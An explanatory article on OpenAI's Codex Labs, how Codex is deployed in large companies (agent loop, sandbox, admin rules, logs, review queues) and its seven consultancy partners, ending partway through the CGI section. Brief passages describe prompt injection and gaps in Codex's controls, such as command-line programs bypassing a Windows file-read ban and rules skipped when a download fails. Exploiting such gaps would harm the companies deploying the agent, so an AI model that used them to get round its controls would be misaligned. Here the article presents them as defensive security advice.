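# Codex Labs and OpenAI's consultancy partnerships

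## Codex and OpenAI's business customers before April 2026

Codex is a coding agent made by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a program's files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until a software task is done. OpenAI sells Codex to individual programmers and to companies. OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026), published on 21 April, introduced Codex Labs, a service that sends OpenAI specialists into customer organizations. It also named seven consulting and IT services firms that would help large companies adopt Codex.

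By April 2026, Codex was about a year old and its user numbers were rising fast, so it isn't obvious why OpenAI wanted consultants. The reason depends on what a company must provide before Codex can do useful work there, and on which companies could provide it themselves.

### From a written request to a tested change

In 2021, before the current product existed, OpenAI gave the name Codex to a model that powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code as a programmer types. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, told VentureBeat in February 2026 that people then used AI for small chunks of code. He said developers began "delegating entire features" after two stronger models came out in August and December 2025.

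In March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex* documentation included an example of a smaller job, fixing a bug in an application's settings screen. When a user switches on alerts and clicks Save, the screen shows "Saved", but the switch is off again after a refresh. The programmer describes the bug and lists five steps that reproduce it. The programmer also asks Codex not to change the API (the fixed form in which other programs exchange data with this one), to keep the fix small and, if feasible, to add a regression test, which will fail if the same bug returns. Finally, the programmer asks Codex to reproduce the bug, propose a patch and run checks, in that order.

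Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains what Codex does with a request like this. Bolin is an engineer at OpenAI. Applied to the settings bug, the steps run roughly as follows:

1. Codex assembles a prompt, the text that the model will process. The programmer's request comes last. Ahead of it go general instructions, a list of available tools, a statement of which folders are open for editing and when to ask permission, and any standing instructions for the project.
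2. The model's output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here the first output would probably be a request to run the command that starts the application.
3. Codex runs that command and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The longer prompt goes back to the model, which produces the next request: open this file, change these lines, run this test.
5. When the model produces a message for the user and no further tool request, the turn is over.

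Codex can repeat this loop many times in one turn. For a similar bug, ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a run in which the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code, tests again, fixes a style error and tests once more. Bolin says a turn can potentially include hundreds of tool calls. Every query includes the whole history, so the prompt keeps growing towards the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. Codex also keeps the beginning of each prompt identical to the previous one so that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. This reuse makes the computing work grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than the square of its length.

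In the documentation's settings example, the agent is meant to repeat the five steps after the fix. The programmer can then have it run the smallest relevant set of tests and report the results. A person still has to read the change, and OpenAI advises treating it like any other pull request, a proposed change that colleagues inspect before it joins the main code.

All of this requires an application that starts on one machine and has useful tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says that agents perform best with a configured development environment, reliable tests and clear documentation. Young software companies usually have these, but many old corporate systems don't, which leaves Codex with few ways to check its work.

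### The model and the harness

Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who heads Codex, describing the agent as "the model, and then the harness". The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which opens files, runs commands, keeps the history and applies the permission rules. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the harness can also work with other models if they are served through a compatible interface.

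A sandbox limits what Codex's commands can access, and an approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for permission. With the usual settings for a project under version control, Codex can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network.

Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a customer connects through MCP, a common standard for plugging outside services into an AI system, have to enforce their own limits. Codex does require approval for destructive actions by these tools, but according to OpenAI it does so when the tool labels the action as destructive. This gap matters more to a bank than to a hobbyist. A company would normally connect its ticket system and customer database through MCP, so someone has to check each of those connections.

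Every customer can buy the same model. Much of the work of adapting Codex to a particular company is on the harness and what the company attaches to it. Engineers or outside contractors can do this work without knowing how to train an AI.

### Where Codex ran by April 2026

OpenAI released the first version of Codex in April 2025 as Codex CLI, a command-line program that runs on the programmer's own computer. A cloud version followed on 16 May 2025. It runs each task in an isolated environment with a copy of the code, and at launch a task typically took 1 to 30 minutes. The programmer could then read the logs and test results and open a pull request from there. Codex also had an extension for code editors such as VS Code.

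OpenAI released the Codex desktop app for macOS on 2 February 2026 and for Windows on 4 March. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* presented it as a place to supervise several agents at once, each working on its own copy of the code so they don't overwrite one another. All these forms of Codex use the same harness, according to Bolin, so a team could move between them without learning a new agent.

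Five days before the launch of Codex Labs, OpenAI updated Codex again, adding some features that have little to do with programming. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes a new ability to operate other applications on a Mac by seeing, clicking and typing, along with a built-in browser, a preview of memory across tasks, and more than 90 plugins.

### Growth before the launch

OpenAI usually reports weekly active users, the number of people who used Codex at least once in a given week. Kahn's article gave a figure of more than 1.6 million in early March. On 19 March OpenAI (2026), announcing that it would buy the programming-tools company Astral, put the number at over 2 million. On 8 April Denise Dresser (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that Codex had "just hit" 3 million. The post of 21 April gave more than 4 million. The number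 grew from two million to three million in about three weeks and passed four million about two weeks later.

The Next Web's *OpenAI recruits Cognizant and CGI to take Codex into enterprise software shops* (2026), published on 21 April, still gave 3 million users, while Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* had the newer figure. The Next Web also dated the 1.6 million figure to the desktop app's launch in early February, which looks too early. That figure dates from the end of February or the first days of March. Kahn reported that the count had more than tripled since a new model came out in February. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), from June, described just over 5 million users as more than six times the number at the app's launch, which implies roughly 0.8 million at launch.

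OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026), dated 2 April, reported that the number of Codex users within ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise, the subscriptions for companies, had grown sixfold since January. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that the total number of Codex users had grown threefold since the start of the year. Business use was apparently growing faster than the rest, but OpenAI did not say how many business users it had in January, so the sixfold rise could involve tens of thousands of people or several hundred thousand.

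All these counts come from OpenAI. From 2 February the company included Codex in the free version of ChatGPT and in its cheap Go plan for a limited time, and it doubled the usage limits for paying subscribers. Some of the spring growth must therefore have come from people who paid nothing. OpenAI also called the same population "users", "builders" and "developers" in different posts, though a weekly count of users doesn't show how many of them write software for a living.

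Most people with a business subscription were not using Codex. In its pricing post of 2 April, OpenAI reported more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT and more than 2 million weekly Codex users of all kinds. It also introduced Codex-only seats, billed by use with no fixed fee, so that small groups could run a limited trial without buying a full subscription for everyone.

### What business customers were worth to OpenAI

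Dresser put the business share of OpenAI's revenue at more than 40% in April 2026 and expected it to equal the consumer share by the end of the year. TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies* reported that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already told CNBC in January that the share was roughly 40% and might approach 50% by year-end.

OpenAI was doing less well against its competitors. Kahn cited data from Ramp, a business-expense company that is also a Codex customer. In a year, OpenAI's share of business invoices for AI chatbots had dropped from almost 90% to about 35%, while Anthropic's had climbed from just over 10% to more than 60%. A survey of 100 very large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which VentureBeat summarized, was more favorable to OpenAI. In it, 78% of technology chiefs had OpenAI models in routine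 use and 44% had Anthropic's. Both can be right, since the survey measured whether a company used a supplier at all and Ramp's data track invoices among its own clients. But Anthropic was also ahead in the survey in software development, the market Codex is in.

### What a systems integrator does

The companies that OpenAI named as Codex customers in these months were mostly technology firms, such as Notion, Ramp, Cisco, Nvidia and GitHub. The airline Virgin Atlantic, one of the few exceptions, used Codex to extend the test coverage of its software and to reduce technical debt, the backlog of old shortcuts that makes a program hard to change. A firm like Notion has programmers who can install an agent, write its instructions and decide what it may access, but many large companies do not.

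A systems integrator is a firm that companies pay to connect new software to their existing systems and, often, to maintain the result for years. A bank's account ledger, for example, may run on programs written decades ago. The mobile app, card payments, fraud checks and reports to regulators all draw on that ledger, and several of them probably came from different suppliers. When the bank buys something new, the integrator connects it to the old systems, moves data across, tests that nothing else breaks, documents the change for auditors and trains the staff. An airline needs the same work for its reservations, check-in, crew rosters and maintenance records, where a bad connection can keep aircraft on the ground. OpenAI calls the largest of these firms "global systems integrators", or GSIs.

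Large companies buy through such firms partly because they lack staff and partly out of habit. The integrator already has a contract, has passed the security checks and knows whom to call when something fails. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65% of companies preferred to buy from an existing supplier when they could, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. The question was about software products, but a consultancy that has worked with a company for ten years offers much the same advantages. Coding agents add another reason, because when a bank has handed its old software to an integrator, the integrator's programmers are the ones who would use Codex on it.

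Dresser told CNBC that OpenAI had turned to consultancies because of their deep relationships with the businesses it wanted to reach, TechInformed reported. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI's own sales staff could reach companies with strong engineering teams, but companies that were complex, regulated or reliant on legacy systems needed help with integration and compliance, which consultancies could provide on a large scale.

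OpenAI has consistently described installation as the obstacle. Its *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) opened by stating that companies were limited by how they build and run agents, not by the intelligence of the models. That view is convenient for a company that sells models. Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI's Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy* offers a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI fell behind Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork products in the workplace and had to catch up. Both could be true. More help with installation will make a large difference if companies want Codex and can't get it running, but much less if their programmers would rather have Claude Code.

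### The Frontier Alliances

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced the Frontier Alliances, multi-year partnerships with the consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. They centred on Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents across a company. OpenAI gave the example of an agent that handles a customer's complaint from start to finish. It looks up the customer's record, checks company policy, files the update and passes the case to a person only when necessary.

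McKinsey and BCG were to advise executives on where to begin, how to reorganize work around agents and how to get staff to use them. Accenture and Capgemini would also give advice, and would connect Frontier to the client's systems and data. All four firms agreed to set up a dedicated practice and have staff certified on OpenAI's technology. In return they got technical support, a view of OpenAI's plans and access to its product and research teams. They were to work with OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, who build and launch systems inside a customer's organization. Forrester later called the status of launch partner "vaguely defined", but noted that only four of the ten best AI consultancies in its early-2026 evaluation could claim it.

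The Next Web described the April Codex partnerships as an engineering effort aimed at software teams, narrower than the Frontier Alliances' work on strategy and deployment. A Frontier project might start with an executive asking how customer service should work in three years, while a Codex project is more likely to start with a head of engineering who has a backlog of old code and too few tests. This difference probably explains why Accenture and Capgemini are partners in both programs, while McKinsey and BCG, which mainly gave advice in Frontier, are not Codex partners.

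In February, Sottiaux told Kahn that very little in Codex was specific to coding and that OpenAI meant to extend it to non-technical workers. By 21 April, OpenAI was promoting Codex for briefs, plans and checklists in the same post that announced the integrators would sell it to software teams.

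## What Codex Labs offers and how Codex enters a large company's work

OpenAI described Codex Labs in one short paragraph of its launch post. OpenAI specialists hold workshops and working sessions with teams inside a customer's organization. The teams learn where Codex fits, how to connect it to the way they already work, and how to get from early use to what OpenAI calls "repeatable deployment". Interested companies could fill out a form or ask their OpenAI contact.

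OpenAI gave no price or length for a lab. It didn't say how many specialists it had, how many each customer would get, how it would choose among applicants, or what result would count as a success. It said demand was growing faster than its ability to help, so some companies presumably had to wait.

The April offer was mostly training, but press coverage made it sound like a larger commitment. The Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI would place specialists "directly inside customer organizations" to help integrate the technology into existing systems. OpenAI used nearly the same phrase, "directly into organizations", but said the customer's teams would learn how to integrate Codex. Someone who read only the news report might expect OpenAI's engineers to stay for months and connect Codex to the company's ticket system. That is closer to the work of forward deployed engineers, for whom OpenAI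 launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, in May.

The form for requesting a lab has a little more detail. OpenAI's *Bring Codex Labs to your company* lists four kinds of help:

- demonstrations built around how the customer's teams write, review, debug and document software
- practical guidance for developers, reviewers, technical leads and "internal champions", the employees who promote the tool to their colleagues
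- help with redesigning workflows and connecting Codex to existing tools
- working sessions on the teams' own questions, which should end with next steps they can act on.

The form also offers "OpenAI experts and certified partners onsite", while the launch post mentioned only OpenAI's experts when describing the labs. A customer who asks for a lab may therefore get an OpenAI employee, a consultant, or both. The form doesn't give a lab's price or length either.

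### Accounts of actual labs

No customer appears to have published an account of a lab held in its own offices. OpenAI (2026) mentioned Codex Labs again on 22 May, in a post about the research firm Gartner's ranking of coding agents, but did not give the number of labs or any results.

The nearest thing is a public "Codex Lab" in San Francisco, advertised by Eliza, a firm that calls itself an official OpenAI services partner, in a space that OpenAI sponsored. The program allowed half an hour for introductions, half an hour for a detailed look at Codex, and an hour for participants to build their own app or automation. Codex would judge the entries, and the winner would get an iPad. Participants had to bring a laptop with Codex installed and pay for their own usage. Meetup's *Codex Labs* listing, for a workshop with much the same format and the same prize, predates the April launch, so the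 name was already in use.

OpenAI staff had also held comparable sessions. Martin (2026), in *AICoP*, describes one at Columbia University in March, where two OpenAI employees showed people with and without technical backgrounds how to use Codex to build applications, automate workflows and make sense of messy data.

Building an app from nothing in an hour is unlike working inside a bank, where developers have old code to deal with and a security department to satisfy. Judging by the request form, a company lab is probably longer and more specific. But if it resembles these evenings, the customer's own staff or its systems integrator will do most of the work after the specialists leave.

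### The customers named at launch

OpenAI's launch post named five companies as examples of Codex in use, including Virgin Atlantic, whose work on test coverage is described above. Ramp uses Codex to speed up code review, and Notion uses it to build new features quickly. The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses it for jobs such as incident response, which means finding out why a live system has failed and restoring it. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, uses it to understand large codebases that depend on one another.

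The biggest claim is also about Cisco. In the May post, OpenAI said that Cisco had used Codex to develop most of AI Defense, a security platform, and had cut delivery time from several quarters to weeks. OpenAI didn't explain how Cisco had estimated the longer time. AI Defense was also a product under development, which is easier for an agent to work on than a thirty-year-old billing system.

All five companies were already using Codex when Codex Labs launched, so their results can't be credited to the new service. The examples are more useful as a list of possible starting points, which carry very different risks. An engineer may lose an afternoon if Codex misdescribes how two programs fit together, but customers may be locked out for longer if it proposes a bad change during an outage.

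### An owner and a first set of tasks

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup*, a post on an independent blog about Codex, that OpenAI published its first dedicated setup guide for Codex administrators on 14 May 2026. The guide put OpenAI's instructions on access, permissions and logging in one reference for the first time. The documentation has kept changing, but the order of the setup steps is fairly stable.

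A company first needs to put someone in charge of the rollout. In a quickstart for administrators from late November 2026, OpenAI advises customers to decide who owns the rollout, who can administer the workspace (the company's shared account) and which employees need ChatGPT, Codex or both. Companies that put this off tend to find later that nobody is sure who decides on sign-in, security settings or usage limits. Automatic account creation can also be unexpectedly expensive. It may already be switched on in a new workspace, in which case anyone who signs in with a company email address can get a full seat at the normal rate.

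OpenAI's *Admin Setup* suggests writing tests, fixing bugs and exploring code as first tasks. A new user might ask Codex to find bugs in a codebase, then to improve test coverage by following the patterns of the existing tests. Both are sensible first tasks because listing suspected bugs changes no code and a new test is unlikely to break the product. OpenAI's 2025 guide to how its own engineers use Codex similarly begins with understanding unfamiliar code. The engineers use Codex to find a feature's core logic or trace how data moves through a system, often when they are new to that part of the code or investigating an incident.

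The size of a task matters as much as the kind. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends breaking complex work into smaller steps, which are easier for Codex to test and for people to review. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that a request include the goal, the relevant files and errors, the constraints, and the conditions that must be met for the task to count as done. For a complicated task, the programmer can have Codex write a plan first or ask questions until a vague idea becomes specific. OpenAI lists skipping the plan as a common mistake.

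Companies also need to be careful about what they conclude from a pilot. Teams that volunteer for one probably have tidy code and good tests, so Codex will look better there than it would in the rest of the company. It would help to include at least one awkward old program from the start. OpenAI also labels some features "beta". The manual describes these as fine for most pilots but recommends "stable" features for production, so a pilot that depends on a beta feature may need rework before the company can rely on it.

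### Access to the code

An administrator only has to turn on a setting to allow local use of Codex, but the cloud version requires the company to install a connector to GitHub, the service where many programmers store code and review each other's changes.

In the May version of its setup guide, OpenAI said that Codex cloud required code to be hosted on GitHub's own cloud service. A company that kept its code on its own servers, or with another provider, had to build something similar with the Codex SDK, a toolkit for running Codex from other programs. Many of the large, regulated companies that OpenAI wanted to reach through integrators are probably in that position. Building and maintaining such a setup is ordinary work for an integrator, but it takes far more work than turning on Codex cloud.

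By 1 June, OpenAI was developing a connector for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Enterprise Deployment* that the connector issues short-lived credentials for each operation and gives Codex no more access than the user already has. It also follows branch protection rules, which can, for example, block unreviewed changes to the main code. An administrator of the company's GitHub has to install the connector, and the network team has to let OpenAI's addresses through the firewall.

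These dependencies cause many of the delays at this stage. The person who manages ChatGPT for a company often doesn't control its code, and a GitHub administrator may have to approve each code repository that Codex will access. OpenAI's network addresses can also change, so the setup guide recommends checking them automatically. Otherwise, a firewall with an outdated list could block Codex for no obvious reason.

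Employees' permissions also cause trouble. Adding employees to a group called "Codex users" gives them no permissions until an administrator assigns the group a role. In its quickstart, OpenAI recommends planning groups and roles before inviting employees, because some may otherwise get broader or narrower access than the company intended.

### A place for Codex to run

Using Codex in the cloud then requires creating an environment, the isolated container in which Codex works. The setup guide suggests starting with the repository (a project's code and its history) most relevant to the developers. Codex inspects the code and adjusts the environment automatically, and OpenAI advises against advanced configuration until a specific performance problem appears.

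By default, a cloud agent has no internet access while it works. This protects against prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in a web page or file and the model treats it as an instruction. Administrators can let users turn on access for an environment, and users can limit it to certain websites and kinds of request.

Running Codex in an isolated container improves security but can make it harder to work on old software. Suppose an insurer's claims program won't start without a database in the company's own data center. If the container can't reach that database, Codex can't run the program to reproduce a bug or test a fix. Simpler setup problems have the same effect. OpenAI notes in its advice on good practice that many apparent quality problems are really setup problems, such as the wrong working folder, missing write access or missing tools. A company that overlooks this may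 blame the model and give up on Codex without having tested it properly.

OpenAI's post of 22 May 2026 listed recent Codex updates that give companies with such systems more options. One was Remote SSH, which lets programmers use Codex in development environments that their company manages. SSH is a standard way of working on another computer over an encrypted connection. The company's machine can have the right tools and a connection to internal systems, which laptops often lack. Another update was Codex on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. A company that already does its computing with Amazon may find this easier to approve than a new supplier.

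Four days earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced a partnership with the computer maker Dell Technologies for customers who keep data on their own premises. Codex would connect with the Dell AI Data Platform, which businesses use to store and organize that data. OpenAI and Dell would also explore connecting Codex to the Dell AI Factory, which runs companies' AI workloads, so that it could help prepare data, run tests and deploy applications there.

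A Dell executive spoke of companies deploying AI "within their premises", but OpenAI described bringing Codex closer to the data and did not say that its model would run on the customer's hardware. A company that has to keep its code on site would want to know exactly what leaves the site, and when.

OpenAI also wanted better environments for long-running tasks. On 12 June, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex* that OpenAI planned to buy Ona for this purpose, subject to approval. The environment matters more for long tasks because a programmer's laptop may go to sleep or lose its connection before the agent finishes.

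Each new place to run Codex gives the company another set of controls to check. Harmonic Security's *Securing Codex Best Practice* points out that a sandbox on a programmer's computer does not protect a container in OpenAI's cloud, the two places where Codex originally ran. Harmonic sells security products, so it has a reason to emphasize such gaps, but this one follows directly from how Codex works.

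### Project instructions and tests

Codex then needs information about how the company builds software. Most of it goes into AGENTS.md, a text file that holds the project's standing instructions. OpenAI recommends that the file cover the layout of the code, the commands that start and test the program, the team's conventions, forbidden actions, and how to tell that a task is complete.

There can be several such files, perhaps one for a whole repository and another for only the folder with the payment code. If they conflict, Codex follows the one closest to where it is working. A Codex command drafts a first version, but OpenAI tells users to edit it to match how the team actually works. OpenAI also prefers a short, accurate file to a long one with vague rules. When Codex makes the same mistake twice, OpenAI advises the team to ask it what went wrong and add a rule.

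Teams often type these rules into every request, where colleagues can't see them and people forget them. Another common mistake is leaving out the build and test commands, so Codex can write a change but can't check whether it works. This may be hard to fix in an old system, because the only person who knew how to build the program may have left years ago, and someone would have to work out the commands again before writing them down.

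If the program has few tests, writing some is a natural first job for Codex, but the tests need careful review. An agent that derives tests from existing code tends to record what the program does now, including its bugs. For example, a test might confirm that a refund rounds down when the contract requires it to round up. Someone who knows the business, who may not be a programmer, has to catch that.

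The instruction files also create a security risk. Anyone who can change AGENTS.md can influence what Codex does for every colleague on that project. Harmonic Security therefore recommends reviewing changes to the file as carefully as changes to code, and approving plugins and outside connections in advance.

### Permissions

Codex's sandbox and approval settings are useful to a company only if employees can't switch them off. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two ways for administrators to set them. Requirements are limits that users can't override. Managed defaults are starting values that return each time Codex starts, but users can change them during a session, so a company can't rely on them to enforce its safety rules.

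In OpenAI's examples of requirements, an administrator can forbid the command that deletes files, or have Codex ask before it records a change or sends it to a shared repository. The administrator can also bar Codex from reading the files where programmers usually keep passwords and access keys, rule out the modes in which Codex never asks for permission or has full access to the computer, and approve a short list of outside connections while disabling all others. Central rules for commands can only restrict Codex, so they can't permit something that a stricter rule forbids.

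Several details could surprise a security team:

1. Codex downloads the central rules from OpenAI when a user signs in with a business account, and it keeps a copy. If there's no valid copy and the download fails, Codex starts anyway, without those rules. A company that can't accept this can also install a rules file on each computer.
2. Different groups can have different rules, but a user who belongs to two groups gets only the first matching set. If the first set limits Codex to reading and the second requires approval for commands, only the first limit applies.
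3. On Windows, the ban on reading certain files covers Codex's own file tools. It doesn't cover programs that Codex starts through the command line.
4. Companies can require Codex to run their own checking scripts at certain moments, for example before each command. Codex enforces the setting, but the company has to deliver the scripts to every machine itself.

OpenAI lists granting full access too early as a common mistake. It advises starting with tight settings and loosening them only for trusted projects or particular workflows. But if the settings are so tight that Codex asks for approval fifty times a day, people will probably stop reading the requests. To address this, OpenAI offers an automatic reviewer that handles requests under a policy each company can adapt, for example to refuse anything that would expose private code to an untrusted destination.

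### Logs

A company that gives an agent access to its code will want to know what the agent did. OpenAI's *Governance and Observability* describes a dashboard of usage figures, a connection for exporting those figures to the company's own reports, and a separate connection for detailed records. These records include the text of requests and responses, who ran a task, when, and with which model.

OpenAI keeps these records for up to 30 days, so an investigator who starts after six weeks may find nothing unless the company has copied them to its own systems. The records also omit anyone who signs in with an API key, a code that bills usage to a separate developer account, instead of a ChatGPT account. The central rules may not apply to these users either, because Codex fetches those rules after a ChatGPT sign-in. A careful company would decide early who may use API keys.

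Harmonic Security points out that information about a company's Codex use is spread over several systems, with adoption data in one, evidence for investigations in another and live activity in a third. It recommends sending the important records to the company's central security monitoring before many people have access to Codex.

The dashboard can show that people use Codex, but not whether the software has improved. OpenAI doesn't provide measures of code quality. It also leaves out the number of lines Codex writes, which it calls a noisy proxy for productivity that can encourage the wrong behavior. This is reasonable, since anyone can produce more lines. But customers have to find their own evidence of improvement, such as the number of faults that reach users or the time from a request to a release. They would need to record those figures before they start using Codex, which a company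 in a hurry might not do.

### Review, and the queue in front of it

Every useful change Codex makes goes to a reviewer, and Codex can help with the review too. It can review a pull request automatically when someone opens it, or when a colleague asks for a review in a comment. OpenAI reports that Codex reviews all of OpenAI's pull requests. Teams can write review rules in AGENTS.md. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* also covered a separate security review.

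An automatic review doesn't settle who is responsible for the change, though. A bank will still want a named person to approve a change to its payment system. If the same kind of model wrote and checked the code, it may have missed the same fault both times. The usage reports show how many comments Codex made and whether people reacted to them positively or negatively, but not how many faults it overlooked.

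An invented example shows why this step can decide whether Codex is worth the money. A department writes 200 code changes a week and can review 250, so nothing waits for long. Then it adopts Codex, and its output rises to 400. The reviewers still manage 250, so the queue grows by 150 changes every week:

- changes waiting after *n* weeks = 150 × *n*
- waiting time for a new change = 150 × *n* ÷ 250 = 0.6 × *n* weeks

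After ten weeks, 1,500 changes are waiting for review, and a programmer who submits one that day will wait six weeks. The department writes twice as much code as before but finishes only 25% more, 250 changes a week instead of 200. The rest of the code changes while this work waits, so some of it will no longer fit and somebody will have to redo it. The usage dashboard would still show strong results throughout, despite the backlog.

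To stop the queue from growing, the department needs to review 400 changes a week, 60% more than it can now. If Codex's own reviews save the department's reviewers a fraction *f* of the time they spend on each change, the department can review 250 ÷ (1 − *f*) changes a week, which reaches 400 when *f* is 37.5%. That would not shrink the existing backlog of 1,500 changes, which would take 30 weeks to clear with a capacity of 450 a week.

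The department could also write fewer changes and use Codex more for work that doesn't add to the review queue, such as explaining old code or checking a colleague's change before submission. Smaller changes would help if they are quicker to review. Reviewers may be tempted to skim, which would clear the queue and make output appear to double, but faults would show up in the product months later.

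The arithmetic holds as long as writing speeds up more than reviewing does, even though real changes vary in how long they take to review and few departments would see their output suddenly double. It's a good sign that OpenAI includes reviewers among the people its labs are meant to help. The sessions can teach reviewers to work faster, but a company may also have to move people from writing to reviewing, which only its own managers can do.

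### From one team to many

When a pilot goes well, the company has to repeat it in teams that didn't volunteer. Codex's Team Config feature helps by letting a company distribute the same settings, command rules and skills to everyone. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one job, such as drafting release notes or checking a pull request against a list. OpenAI suggests starting with two or three real uses for each skill instead of trying to cover every case.

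OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, offers a session for IT administrators on this stage. It covers approval settings, central policies, connections to other tools and standardizing repositories. This last step may take the longest. If forty teams all start and test their programs differently, each team needs its own instructions for Codex, and someone has to keep them all up to date. In separate advice on launching a ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI Academy recommends testing sign-in with a small group and checking that security controls work before a wide rollout.

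A company can widen access in steps. OpenAI suggests one group for Codex users and a smaller one for the people who manage its settings and reporting, with further levels for early adopters or teams that handle sensitive work. It also recommends surveys, since administrators can't tell from usage figures why a team has stopped using the tool. The company has to review its choices regularly because OpenAI keeps adding features. On 25 August, OpenAI released an Admin plugin that lets administrators analyze usage, manage members and change limits in a single conversation.

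Some problems, such as dividing costs between departments, appear only when Codex spreads beyond a pilot team with a single budget. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, a single Codex task can set off dozens of calls to the model, so it's hard to tell which team or project caused a given cost. OpenAI's reports include usage for each person, but a company that wants to charge its departments has to match people to budgets itself.

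Scheduled work is usually the last thing to add. Codex can run a skill on a schedule with nobody present, such as a nightly scan for likely bugs. OpenAI's list of common mistakes includes automating a task before it works reliably by hand. Harmonic Security would give scheduled jobs tighter limits than ordinary sessions, a separate copy of the code to work on, and a clear condition for stopping.

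## What the seven consultancies agreed to do

OpenAI gave the same two jobs to all seven firms: Accenture, Capgemini, CGI, Cognizant, Infosys, PwC and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). They help large customers find good uses for Codex in software work and take those uses from pilots with a few teams to production deployment, where Codex is part of routine work and someone is accountable for it. They also use Codex themselves. OpenAI wrote on 21 April that the firms were already doing this and changing how their own teams operate, to build "repeatable ways to bring Codex to customers".

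Using Codex in-house should make the client work easier. Suppose an integrator sets up Codex for fifty of its programmers who maintain an insurer's claims system. They have to write the project instructions, decide which commands need approval and work out how many changes their reviewers can handle in a week. The next insurer will need much the same, so the integrator can adapt this setup. But if that insurer's old system has no tests, or its lawyers won't let its code be sent outside the company, the integrator may have to redo the hardest parts.

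The two jobs also overlap, because many of an integrator's programmers work on clients' software. A firm can truthfully report that its engineers use Codex even if they use it on a client's code, which the client presumably had to agree to.

OpenAI published few terms. It didn't say how many customers a firm had to bring into production, gave no dates and didn't define "production-ready". Most of the detail comes from the firms' own announcements, in which "as part of the agreement" points to a contract term and "with the goal of" points to an aim. But the announcements don't reproduce the contracts, so outsiders can't tell what happens if a firm trains fewer people than it promised.

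In these announcements, Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, gave CGI, Cognizant and Infosys the same statement with only the name changed. Dresser credited each firm with "deep expertise in large-scale software transformation" and listed four kinds of work: modernizing old code, automating code review, finding security flaws and developing applications.

At least five of the seven consultancies had dealings with OpenAI before April. Codex was added to those relationships, and several firms report on their OpenAI work as a whole, so the Codex part is hard to separate.

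### Accenture

On 1 December 2025, Accenture (2025) committed to giving tens of thousands of its staff ChatGPT Enterprise. It also expected to have more people trained through OpenAI Certifications than any other organization, but gave no number. The two companies launched a program to help clients bring AI into every part of their business. OpenAI (2025) described itself as "one of" Accenture's primary AI partners, which leaves Accenture room to work with OpenAI's competitors. Accenture joined the Frontier Alliances in February 2026.

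Accenture was the only one of the seven that OpenAI quoted in its April launch post. Lan Guan, its chief AI officer, said staff were using Codex to get from "static requirements" to working solutions "in hours, not weeks". Static requirements are written descriptions of the software, which a client typically approves before anyone builds it. A quick prototype lets the client try the software and ask for changes while they are still easy to make.

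That helps at the start of a project. A prototype doesn't have to pass a security check, handle real customer data or keep working when thousands of people use it at once. OpenAI wanted the consultancies mainly for the later stages, when those requirements apply. Guan gave no number of users, projects or finished systems.

OpenAI has since published another statement from Guan on its page for partner firms. The statement is about helping clients "reinvent entire value chains" and doesn't mention Codex. The page also quotes Grant Ries, the chief data and AI officer of the phone company T-Mobile, on IntentCX, a customer service project with Accenture and OpenAI. IntentCX is meant to detect what customers want and how they feel while they are in contact with the company. Ries said T-Mobile was "evaluating" how this could make service faster and more personal, so the project was still a trial.

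### Capgemini

When Capgemini (2026) announced its part in the Frontier Alliances, it said it had 420,000 staff in more than 50 countries. All four firms in that program had promised a practice with certified staff. Capgemini's practice would be a delivery team drawn from across the company, according to the same announcement on the website of its subsidiary Sogeti. Capgemini and OpenAI would also jointly develop products for particular industries.

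Capgemini's web page on the partnership, *Closing the AI opportunity gap with OpenAI*, lists four of these sectors: consumer products and retail, financial services, life sciences, and energy and utilities. Capgemini offers services that include strategy, cloud computing, applications, modernization and managing change among staff.

That page has one sentence on Codex, about OpenAI expanding it worldwide. Capgemini doesn't say there how many of its programmers use Codex, or whether the Frontier team will also handle Codex projects. The team could, because both kinds of work involve connecting an agent to a client's systems and controlling what it may do. But someone who can set up an agent for customer complaints may not know how to restructure a thirty-year-old billing program.

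Capgemini has also invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, so it has a financial interest in OpenAI's installation work beyond its own fees. It received an "Industry AI Delivery Award" at OpenAI's first Partner Summit, in 2026.

### CGI

The Canadian firm CGI had tried OpenAI's tools in Britain for several years before it made OpenAI a global partner. On 27 January 2026, CGI (2026) announced that the two companies would sell and install OpenAI's products together worldwide. CGI would extend ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its consultants and add OpenAI's courses to its own AI training. It would also use its experience with the technology to help OpenAI find better ways to deploy and secure it.

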